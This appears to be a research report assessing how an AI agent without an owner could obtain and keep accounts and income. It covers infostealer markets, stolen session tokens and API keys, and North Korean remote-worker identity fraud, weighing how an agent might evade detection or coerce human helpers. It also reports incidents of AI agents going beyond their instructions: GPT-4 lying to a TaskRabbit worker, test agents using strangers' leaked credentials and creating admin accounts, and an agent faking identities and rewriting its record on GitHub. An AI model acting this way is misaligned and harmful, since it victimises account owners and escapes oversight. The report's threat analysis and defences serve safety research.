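The thief may not need a password. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, and the browser sends it back with each request so that the user doesn't have to log in on every page. Anyone with a copy can send it too. *Shepherd* (2018), a study of login security, found that the authentication cookie alone was enough to take over a session on every site tested. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that cookie theft happens after login, so it bypasses two-factor authentication and any reputation check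 on the login page. The stolen cookies also keep working after the owner removes the malware that copied them.

API keys have a similar weakness. A program cannot answer a prompt on somebody's phone, so a service often accepts the key by itself.

### What an infostealer log contains

An infostealer is malware that copies useful data from a computer and sends it to whoever controls the malware. The bundle from one machine is called a log. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) found that these logs contain passwords, cookies, card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets, saved form entries, the machine's internet address and hardware details, and sometimes a screenshot of the desktop. The 53,896 logs studied in *Tracking What Works* (2026), all from the summer of 2025, also held browsing histories and lists of files, which the researchers used to work out what the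 victim had downloaded. Pirated software, game cheats and phishing emails are common sources of infection.

Different people usually do the stealing and the selling. Developers rent the malware (for roughly $125 to $200 a month in 2022) to customers who spread it and collect the logs. These customers use the logs themselves or sell them, often through a market that takes a commission. A buyer may then test the logins and resell the working accounts one at a time. Some sellers give logs away to attract subscribers, so an agent with no money might find some.

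### What stolen access costs and how long it lasts

Nurmi and colleagues collected 1.8 million victim files that criminals had shared in 2019 and 2020. PayPal logins appeared in 13.5% of them. They also recorded asking prices on Genesis Market, which sold access to infected machines, between April 2019 and May 2022. The median was $5, and 91% of prices fell between $1 and $20. The country made no difference to the price, but the number of compromised services did:

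price = $6.26 + $0.05 × number of services

The average victim had logins for 48 services, which works out to $8.66 for the full set, or about 18 cents per login. That is less than the average price of a verification code for an American phone number. But an agent has no use for most of a stranger's 48 logins, and some of them won't work, so a second market where sellers offered individual accounts is a better guide to the price of a useful login. The median asking price in a sample of 599 advertisements there was $7.

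*Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) describes a Russian market that sold victims' credentials together with copies of their browser fingerprints, the technical details a website uses to recognise a familiar browser. This combination is designed to get past risk-based checks, and could give an agent some of the established history that reCAPTCHA v3 scores favourably.

Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, then tracked sales on that market for 161 days. They could count sales instead of relying on asking prices because the market removed each profile from its listings once it sold. Of the 11,357 profiles they sampled, 1,193 sold. They estimated daily sales of up to 700 profiles across the whole market, worth up to about $4,000. The chance of a sale fell sharply after a profile's first day and was negligible after the sixth. Buyers may expect older profiles to have stopped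 working, or the first buyers may have taken the best ones.

Okta, which sells login security, has more direct evidence on how long sessions last. It examined a free batch of logs from 5,871 machines, released on 2 August 2026, and counted the session tokens that had not expired by that day.

| Provider | Session tokens found | Not yet expired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
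| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |

Google tokens appeared on 71% of the machines. Their theft is especially harmful because a Google account often includes the email address that other services use for password resets. These figures are upper limits, because a service can reject a token before its expiry date, for instance after the owner changes the password, and some owners had presumably done so.

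By contrast, the older study *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) found only 83 stolen authentication cookies in darknet leaks from websites that attackers had hijacked, and attributed this to short expiry times. But the cookies came from just three hijacked web addresses, which may explain the low number equally well. Okta's data suggest that expiry times vary too much between companies for any general figure.

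Okta also found 44,791 tokens in a format that can carry information about the user, and 17.7% of them contained a name, phone number or email address in plain text. An agent could not log in with those details, but it could use them to impersonate the owner even after the token expired.

### Whether raids reduce the supply

Police closed Genesis Market in April 2023. It had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers, including over 80 million credentials, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In a paper published two months later, Nurmi and colleagues recommended that police concentrate on markets like this, because so many thieves depended on one wholesaler.

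Later operations targeted the malware. On 19 May 2025, the FBI seized two sites used to control Lumma, an infostealer that it had identified in at least 1.7 million thefts. Lumma's administrators announced three replacement sites the next day, and the government seized those the day after, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation*. Microsoft, which had counted 394,000 infected Windows computers, took action against another 2,300 domains.

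The security company Trend Micro first saw signs of serious disruption to the infostealer Lumma, then a steady recovery by July. That autumn, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged operators. Lumma's activity fell again and many customers moved to rival infostealers, but activity was rising by late October. Paganini's *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (2026) reports that Bitdefender, another security company, also found that Lumma had recovered. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a competitor filling the gaps left while Lumma was disrupted.

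In November 2025, police took down 1,025 servers used by a second infostealer, Rhadamanthys, and two other kinds of malware. The police found login data for more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets that the thieves had not yet emptied, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025).

In June 2026, police dismantled the servers of a third infostealer, StealC, which had picked up some of Lumma's customers. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), based on data from the Dutch police, covers nearly 385,000 devices infected over just under a year, or about 1,100 a day. By November StealC was back, and police took down more than 100 of its servers. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that the wider operation that week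 found 6.4 million stolen credentials but led to no arrests.

Raids therefore seem to interrupt the supply of logs for months at most. They may have made logs more expensive, but Nurmi and colleagues' price data end in 2022, before any of these raids. The raids more clearly help victims, because police and their partners pass recovered credentials to services such as Have I Been Pwned, so people can check whether their passwords were stolen and change them.

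### Agents that steal credentials themselves

An agent may be able to steal logins itself instead of buying them. In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to build a set of cooperating agents there. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours. They fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

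A person chose the target, got in and wrote the instructions, so these agents had an owner. Thousands of credentials may also yield far fewer usable accounts. But the routine work of collecting them needed no human involvement, and an ownerless agent would have to repeat that work whenever it lost an account. An agent could also use a token within seconds of stealing it, whereas a token that expires within a day is often worthless by the time somebody buys it.

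According to the same Google report, attackers are stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). An ownerless agent needs these two things most.

### The METR key

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, through an app protected by a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server, probably by looking through newly registered websites, and asked one of the agents for its key.

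Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits. The attacker never had to open an account with the AI company, because the key was valid and belonged to an approved customer. The attacker also set up lasting access to the server, so one mistake gave the attacker both the use of a model and a machine to run programs on.

METR says it did not notice sooner because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and its staff were used to strange error messages. The AI company had also donated the credits, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Once staff realised that the extra usage was not part of an evaluation, they traced it to the server, shut the server down and replaced the credentials.

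A month earlier, somebody used a small Mexican software company's Google key to run up $82,314 in charges in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). That was more than 400 times the company's usual monthly bill of $180. The daily cost was of the same order as METR's, but unlike METR, this company was paying for its usage.

Both thieves ran up large charges. An agent that took $6 of model use a day would have doubled the Mexican company's bill, which somebody might have noticed at the end of the month. At METR, the same $6 would not have stood out from the spending on evaluations. An agent that used a large customer's key sparingly could plausibly last much longer than three weeks, although neither case tests this.

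Such keys are not especially common in logs. Okta found 24 that still worked among the 5,871 machines it studied, or about one for every 245. But infostealers mostly infect ordinary people's computers, and keys are more likely to be on servers like the badly protected one the METR key came from.

### Defences against stolen sessions

The simplest defence is to make sessions short. A token that expires after an hour is useless to somebody who buys it the next day. Many services issue tokens like this, but pair them with a longer-lived "refresh token" that obtains new ones, so users don't have to keep logging in. Malware can steal the refresh token as well. If the malware is still on the machine, it can also steal a new token when the owner next logs in. Okta's table suggests that large providers still prefer long sessions, presumably because their customers prefer them too.

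Passkeys replace the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website holds the public key, and the user's device or password manager holds the private key and uses it to sign a challenge from the site. A passkey works only on the site the user created it for, so a fake login page cannot collect anything useful, and there is no password to reuse. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer passkeys, often with a password as a fallback. But passkeys protect only the login step, and an attacker with a stolen session token or API key can get access without logging in.

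Device-bound sessions address that gap. In Google's version, called Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser creates a key pair at login and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip. During the session, the site can ask the browser for fresh proof that it still has the key (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). A thief who copies the cookie to another computer cannot provide this proof, because the key never leaves the chip.

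Device binding could take much of the value out of infostealer logs, but deployment has barely begun. Google made it publicly available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. In May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that it was on by default in Chrome on Windows for users of Workspace, its paid office software. Every other website has to add support on its own servers. Device binding does not stop malware that acts from the victim's own computer while the session is open, and it does not protect API keys. Infostealer developers may also find ways around it, as they quickly did with Google's previous attempt to protect browser data, an encryption scheme introduced in 2024.

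Services can also recheck users during a session. Some of Okta's products reassess a session when the internet address or device changes, and can log the user out everywhere. Companies can accept connections only from a list of approved addresses, which may make a stolen token useless elsewhere, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026). Such lists are impractical for people who log in from home, trains and cafés. Thieves can also route their traffic through an address near the victim, so a check on location alone is weak. Asking for a passkey before a risky action, such as changing the recovery phone number or sending money, is stronger because the thief has only the session, but a thief who just wants to read email or run a model may never trigger that check.

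Alerts and spending caps limit the damage when other defences fail. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers cap spending on a key, and some AI companies log out affected users and remove their payment cards when they detect abuse. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, shortened the life of its credentials and started monitoring its keys for unusual use. Somebody still has to read the alerts, and changing a password doesn't help while the malware is still there.

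### Living on stolen accounts

Money would probably not be the main difficulty for an agent that relied on stolen accounts. At $7 each, an account that lasted two days would cost $3.50 a day to replace, and one that lasted three weeks would cost 33 cents a day. An agent that earns a little could afford even the higher figure. These lifetimes are only illustrations, because they come from the Mexican and METR cases, which involved keys instead of accounts.

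Losing the account is a bigger problem for the agent. An owner who notices the theft can usually get the account back, because the service has the owner's documents and phone number on file and the agent has neither. Strict sign-up checks therefore help with recovery even when they don't prevent theft. If the agent was running on the owner's hosting account, it stops when the owner deletes the server, unless it has a copy elsewhere. If each account lasted three weeks, the agent would need about 17 successful thefts in a row to survive for a year, or several accounts at once, and every theft creates another victim who may complain. Abandoned accounts would be safer for the agent because nobody is watching them, but they are less likely to have a working payment card.

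Stolen accounts are also a poor way to get paid. Earnings on a freelance site go to the owner's bank account, and redirecting them usually prompts a new identity check. Banks can also freeze or reverse transfers. The cryptocurrency wallets found in the Rhadamanthys raid are a serious exception, because nobody can reverse a transfer out of them, and one wallet with a large balance could pay an agent's server bills for years.

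Buying stolen data leaves traces. Genesis Market promised its customers anonymity, but investigators identified its heaviest users and sent hundreds of leads to FBI offices and foreign police. Fortune (2023) reported about 120 arrests. The threat of prison would not deter an agent with no owner, but the same records could lead investigators to its wallet, the accounts it bought and the machine it was using.

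## Case reports of people working and banking under other identities

To earn regular wages, an agent has to satisfy an employer and a bank for months at a time, which is hard with a stolen login. North Korean IT workers have faced the same problem for years. They can write software that foreign companies will pay for, but sanctions prevent those companies from knowingly hiring them, so they work remotely under other people's names. They are the closest observed parallel to an ownerless agent with skills but no usable legal identity.

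### How many companies hired them

North Korea has deployed thousands of these workers, many of them in China and Russia. UN estimates put their earnings at up to $600 million a year, according to Fortune (2025). The US Treasury's figure for 2024 is nearly $800 million, according to The Block's *US sanctions DPRK IT facilitators over crypto transactions in $800 million scheme* (2026). Court cases cover only a small part of that money but give more detail. These are four of them, named after the Americans who helped the workers or the place of the indictment:

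| Case | Period | US companies | Earnings | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | Several years; FBI search in October 2023 | 309 | $17.1 million | $55,000 |
| Wang and Wang, New Jersey | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 |
| Ohio indictment | 2019 to July 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | 64 | Nearly $950,000 | $15,000 |

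The averages are low for American programming work, so many of the jobs were probably part-time or ended within months. The Ohio case, which the Justice Department (2026) announced in October, has not yet gone to trial. CyberScoop reports that Prince ran a company that supplied the workers to employers as contractors.

Hiring checks failed at several hundred companies, but these cases do not show how often they work, because nobody has counted the applications that employers turned down. Stricter vetting may help. Chapman's workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and generally failed, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The IRS does not say which checks stopped them.

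### Borrowing a name

The workers use stolen, invented and borrowed identities. Chapman's group used 68 stolen identities at 309 companies, an average of about 4.5 companies per identity. One identity can therefore be used at several companies, much as one SIM card can be used for several accounts in Maleki and colleagues' model.

Credential lending, in which a real person lets someone else use a properly issued identity, is harder to detect because the owner cooperates. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three Americans, one of them a serving soldier, who let overseas workers write false CVs in their names. In October 2026 a Virginia man with a top secret security clearance pleaded guilty after letting foreigners apply for jobs as him and as a third person. They received nine offers, according to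 Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026).

An agent would need a name for almost any salaried job, and a stolen one might be enough if the employer did few checks. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) advises employers to use E-Verify, a federal system that compares a new employee's details with government records. The FBI also suggests asking for a US passport, several forms of identification or a live check. It says only that these measures can "raise friction", and someone who willingly lends their identity could pass all of them.

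### Rented freelance accounts

Freelance platforms are a more likely starting point for an agent, because a client may care only about the finished work. North Korean workers rent accounts there too. From 2021, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities to use on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. He managed as many as 871 identities, and his customers got work at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*.

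That is about 22 identities for every company. Platforms may have banned many of the accounts, or customers may have had clients whom investigators never identified. The figures don't show which, so the 871 identities are weak evidence of how easily such accounts stay open.

Other workers recruit account holders directly. Heiner, a member of the Security Alliance's intelligence team, says workers have shifted from looking for work to recruiting collaborators, some of whom don't know what they are part of. The FBI says workers also pay to use Americans' professional networking accounts, which often have years of genuine activity. A new agent that could not produce such a history itself could rent one of these accounts.

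Several governments listed signs of such accounts in July 2026, in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). Some of them would apply to an agent:

| Warning sign | Would an agent show it? |
|---|---|
| The account holder's name differs from the name on the payment account | Yes, unless the lender also receives the money |
| Several accounts use one identity document | Yes, if copies of the agent share a name |
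| Several accounts log in from one internet address | Yes, if copies run on one server without hiding it |
| The account stays logged in for very long periods, or its total working hours are implausible | Yes, unless the agent limits its hours |
| Contact and bank details change often | Only if it keeps losing accounts |

An agent could easily avoid the signs that depend on its working habits, but the payment name is harder to deal with. Because of Upwork's name-matching rule, for example, someone who rents an account also depends on its owner to pass on the earnings. The governments give no error rates for these signs, and honest users produce some of them. A freelancer who travels, for instance, may log in from many IP addresses.

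### Turning up for a check

A salaried job can require someone to appear in person or on camera. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes accomplices who appear on camera in video interviews while the worker, blaming technical trouble, answers by phone or chat. Other helpers take identity documents to an employer in person for Form I-9, which US employers complete to verify a new employee's right to work. The FBI says workers also pay Americans to take drug tests and give fingerprints.

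The three people who lent their identities in the Georgia case helped the workers using them get through interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Even demanding checks can fail when one person takes them and another does the job.

An agent could perhaps generate a face for a video call, since altered images have already passed some banks' checks. It would need a human helper to provide a urine sample or fingerprints. The workers had less of an advantage over an agent here than it seems, because they were in the wrong country and didn't physically match the documents.

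### Keeping a laptop online

Many employers send new staff a laptop and expect it to connect from the employee's home. The workers therefore pay Americans to run laptop farms, homes where a helper receives these computers, keeps them online and sets them up for remote control from abroad. The FBI took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

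Laptop farms seem to be getting smaller. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that investigators in the Wang case searched eight locations in October 2024 and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-control devices, about nine per location. In September 2026 the FBI seized about 187 devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, fewer than five per home. Some of those homes were only suspected farms, so the average for actual farms may be higher. The FBI separately reports that workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that a single raid does less damage.

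An agent would need this help only if its employer shipped equipment, because someone would have to unpack the computer and plug it in. Freelance work can avoid this problem, although Didenko also paid people in three states to host computers for his customers.

### Receiving the wages

A money mule is a person who receives money through their own account and passes it on for somebody else. Some mules know they are helping criminals, and others believe a false story about a job or a friend in need. The North Korean schemes used mules and several other routes:

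- Chapman had workers' wages paid into her own accounts by direct deposit and sent the money overseas.
- The three lenders in Georgia let workers open bank accounts in their names.
- The Wangs set up shell companies with no employees, and the companies' accounts received millions of dollars from employers.
- Didenko gave customers access to money transfer businesses, which spared them from opening an account in person at a US bank.

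Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that an uncharged helper in the Ohio case allegedly moved more than $320,000 through accounts opened under false names. Greig (2026) adds in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that the two arrested men allegedly helped workers use fake documents to verify bank accounts.

Banks can look for signs of a mule account, such as wages in several people's names arriving in one account. The FBI says that workers change bank accounts, street addresses and social media accounts unusually often because of bans and other disruptions. Account closures therefore disrupt the workers' activity, but a group that can keep finding replacements can continue.

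The authorities recovered little of the money from these schemes, most of which was already gone. In the Wang case, they seized 29 financial accounts holding tens of thousands of dollars, but the scheme had earned more than $5 million. The court ordered Chapman to forfeit about $285,000 that was still due to go to the North Koreans, less than 2% of what her group earned.

An agent would need similar help with any client who pays by bank transfer. It could ask for cryptocurrency, but the July alert lists such a request as a warning sign, so a cautious client might refuse. The workers often convert their wages to cryptocurrency after they are paid. In October 2026 the Treasury accused two Russians of each laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company, according to *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026).

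### What the helpers cost

Court records give a rough price for this help. In the Georgia case, the three forfeiture orders add up to about $1.28 million, which matches the total wages that the scheme earned. Each order therefore probably equals the wages earned under that man's name, and on that assumption the shares are as follows:

| Helpers | Their pay | Total earnings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
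| Phagnasay (Georgia case) | $3,450 | $681,926 | 0.5% |
| Chapman | $176,850 | $17.1 million | 1% |
| Salazar (Georgia case) | $4,500 | $409,876 | 1% |
| Prince | $89,000 | Nearly $950,000 | 9% |
| The Wangs and four others | Nearly $700,000 | Over $5 million | Up to 14% |
| Travis (Georgia case) | $51,397 | $193,265 | 27% |

The figures for the Georgia men's pay are minimums, and Prince's accomplices may have taken a share. The range is still very wide, and doing more work does not explain it, since all three Georgia men provided much the same services. Travis may have negotiated harder. Helpers cannot compare prices on a public list, as buyers of phone codes can.

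Even the smallest payment is thousands of times the price of an American phone code. An agent with a few dollars could not pay it in advance, but it might be able to pay out of later wages. According to the July alert, people who receive wages for the workers often keep part of each payment as their fee, and an agent could offer the same arrangement. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85–90% of what the workers bring in. An agent with no owner would not have to give up that money, so it could offer a larger share.

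Keeping the lender honest would be harder for an agent than paying them. The lender owns the bank account and could keep the wages, and the agent could hardly complain to the police. It could stop working, which would end the lender's income, but that threat is weak just after a large payment. North Korean workers have threatened violence and have hired people to intimidate laptop hosts at their homes. An agent could send threats and might be able to hire someone to deliver them, but these cases don't show how well that would work without an organisation behind it.

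Helpers also face severe penalties if caught. Phagnasay has to forfeit nearly 200 times what he earned. Chapman received eight and a half years in prison, and Kejia Wang received nine. If potential helpers knew about these penalties, they would presumably ask for more than a few thousand dollars.

### How the schemes came to light

Prince's scheme ran for just over four years, the Wangs' for about three, and the one in the Ohio indictment for roughly six. A scheme can last longer than the accounts it uses, so an individual identity or job may have lasted only a few months. These are also only the schemes that were caught, and undetected ones may have lasted longer.

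The Justice Department's announcements say more about what searches found than about what prompted them. The available details point to several weaknesses.

Otto reports that CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors its customers' networks and assisted the Texas investigation, found that since May 2026 workers had been disguising a video capture card as a webcam and using the same card for several jobs. A single employer would see an ordinary webcam, but a security company with many customers can notice the same device at several of them and link the jobs.

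Keeping many laptops in one place made each discovery more damaging to the scheme. Chapman had attached notes to the laptops in her home naming the company and stolen identity each one was used for, so one search exposed much of the operation. An FBI official quoted in North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) said that each laptop seized in Texas might represent a company that had hired a North Korean worker.

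Payments left records even after the money was gone. Employers reported wages to the tax authorities under the names the workers were using. In the Ohio case, prosecutors say this happened to more than 25 victims of identity theft. A victim who receives a tax bill for a job they never had may well complain, but someone who willingly lent their identity would not. Shell companies also had to put somebody's name on their bank accounts.

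Interviews are useful mainly when the employer knows what to look for. Warning signs include a candidate who avoids follow-up video calls, a stated location that doesn't match the IP address, and a request to send the laptop somewhere new. Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* describes researchers who spent months posing as a cryptocurrency start-up to hire suspected North Korean workers and watch them. This can reveal how workers behave after they are hired, but few employers could afford to do it.

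The US government also offers rewards of up to $5 million for inside information. An ownerless agent has no colleagues to inform on it, but its human helpers could, and the maximum reward is far more than any helper earned in these cases.

The FBI concludes that no single sign is reliable and recommends checking workers' identities repeatedly during employment. It also warns that aggressive controls are unusually likely to harm legitimate remote workers. Companies that filter out names associated with known schemes may reject the people whose identities were stolen.

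The schemes have continued despite raids. US authorities raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states in 2025 and more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026. CrowdStrike expects the Texas operation to have a limited, mostly local effect.

### How closely an agent resembles these workers

The North Korean workers had their government's support and worked in teams, with managers who set earnings targets and specialists who moved the money. They also benefited from personal contact. Kejia Wang, for example, travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was from North Korea. An AI agent would have to recruit strangers online, although the North Koreans increasingly do that too.

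Six workers whom the Treasury sanctioned in October 2026 had earned at least $750,000 since 2025, or about $125,000 each on average. An agent could survive on much less. If it cost $6 a day to run, it would need about $2,200 a year, which a few small freelance jobs could cover. Those jobs might never require it to receive a laptop or take a drug test. The cases are therefore a better guide to agents seeking salaried jobs than to agents that only need to pay for their servers.

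Agents could also do the work more cheaply. Some North Korean workers now get a job and hire a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do it for a fraction of the salary. The worker mainly obtains the identity, manages the helpers and collects the money. A capable agent could do the programming itself and save the freelancer's fee.

Copying itself would be of limited help to an agent. Ten copies doing ten jobs would still need identities, and may need helpers for salaried jobs. At the ratio in the Chapman case, ten jobs would take two or three identities. The copies might also make the same mistakes, so an employer or security company that learned to recognise one could find the rest.

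The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, and it hardly reaches the overseas workers either. Eight defendants in the Wang case remain at large, while the Americans who helped them are in prison. Punishing helpers could therefore hinder an agent too, but it has limited effect when helpers don't understand what they are doing. Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved, as Fortune reported, and workers commonly pose as Chinese nationals or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. An agent could likewise pose as a foreign programmer. The FBI advises the public to refuse any request for personal details or account logins in exchange for payment. Following this advice would protect people from both workers and agents, because they would not have to work out who was asking.

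## Incidents in which AI agents obtained or used accounts

The North Korean cases involve people, so applying them to AI agents requires some guesswork. Other evidence comes directly from agents, though much of it is from tests. Most retellings of the best-known test understate how much of the work people did.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. The test became public in March 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Cox reported in Vice that when the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers' log of the test, confirms that the model made up this excuse by itself, but also shows that the researchers gave it substantial help.

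Researchers gave the model a working TaskRabbit account under a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with a $250 balance. They assigned it the task of hiring somebody to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, asked whether the model was a robot when a second appeared, and solved that too after hearing the model's excuse. By then the login page had timed out, and the researcher ended the test without GPT-4 having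 gotten into the account.

thinkingaides, in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, criticises retellings that left out this help, but says that staff directed GPT-4 to log in. According to the log, the model decided to check the account itself, and the researcher's contribution was the idea of going back to the worker.

The test shows that a hired stranger may open an account for a customer without asking why. TaskRabbit charged $28.64 before the tip, far more than the few cents that many ready-made social media accounts cost. An agent also needs an account on the hiring platform and a way to pay to hire anyone, and the researchers provided both in this test.

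### Agents using their owners' accounts

Agents have since become much more capable, and people have given them access to real accounts. The main cases from 2026 differ in whose identity was behind the account:

| Case | Who ran the agent | Whose identity | Check the agent faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, from January | Individual users | The user's | Registration, which the user started |
| iMessage, January | A software engineer | His own | None, because he had granted access |
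| Hugging Face, May to July | OpenAI | Strangers whose credentials were exposed online | A valid credential |
| GitHub, July | UK AI Security Institute | Invented people | GitHub's sign-up |
| Melbourne gym, reported in August | A gym member | Presumably his own | The gym's booking rules |
| US banks, reported in October | Bank customers | The customer's | A login, using the customer's details |

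Several of these cases involve OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It runs on the user's computer, remembers earlier work and takes instructions through a messaging app, according to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*. To be useful, it needs access to the user's email, calendar and other services.

Moltbook is a social network where agents post and comment, created by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht. Kirk (2026) reports in *Agents run amok* that it listed more than 1.6 million agents within days of its launch in late January. A user registered an agent by downloading a few files, and the site issued an API key that let the agent post. A table of owners held users' names, email addresses and Twitter handles, so Moltbook had a person on record for at least some of its agents.

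These records became public because Moltbook accidentally left its database open. The database also contained the agents' API keys, so anyone who found it could post as somebody else's agent. Kirk adds that some of the 1.6 million were simple spam bots. A striking Moltbook post is therefore poor evidence of an agent's actions or goals, and the number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of agents.

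OpenClaw users also exposed credentials. Kirk describes how the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found control panels open to the internet, with API keys and login tokens for the services that the agents used. An ownerless agent could use such credentials to steal other agents' accounts.

Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that major US banks had found agents in customers' accounts without the banks' authorisation. Some had attempted actions that seemed independent of the user's instructions. Customers had generally granted the agents access and supplied the login details, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026).

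The banks noticed at least some of the agents from activity inside the accounts, but they would have difficulty telling whether a customer was still directing an agent or had stopped supervising it.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described dozens of breaches in which agents improvised ways to reach goals that people had set. In its mildest example, Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, asked an OpenClaw agent to book him into a popular morning gym class, according to Men's Fitness. The agent found that it could book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, then asked whether it could move him up, and the agent cancelled another customer's place as a test.

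The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, treats the case as an example of an agent finding an unintended shortcut (ASD, 2026). It noted that Bird had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent could not reverse it. An identity check would not have prevented the cancellation, because the agent was acting for a genuine customer. The booking system failed to check whether that customer was entitled to cancel the reservation.

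Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). This looks more like faulty software than an agent pursuing a goal, but recipients would still have seen messages from Boyd's own account.

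#### Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no accounts there, so they used other people's. At the time, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. Earlier, in May, agents in unrelated training had found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. The agents used these credentials to create a repository, and one ran a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service through a stranger's account. This gave the agent limited hosting without signing up or providing a payment card.

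On 10 July, an agent found another 14 exposed credentials, confirmed that they worked and shared them with the other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report. From 9 to 13 July, the agents also used a stranger's account at a different company to store files. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports a total of four accounts on four services outside Hugging Face.

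The agents opened some accounts for themselves on an internal OpenAI server that they had already compromised. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created there without having to prove an identity.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without linking it to OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike to check its findings, while METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour separately.

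#### Fake identities on GitHub

The clearest case of an agent obtaining new accounts from an outside service came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test across ten runs.

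In the most serious incident, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

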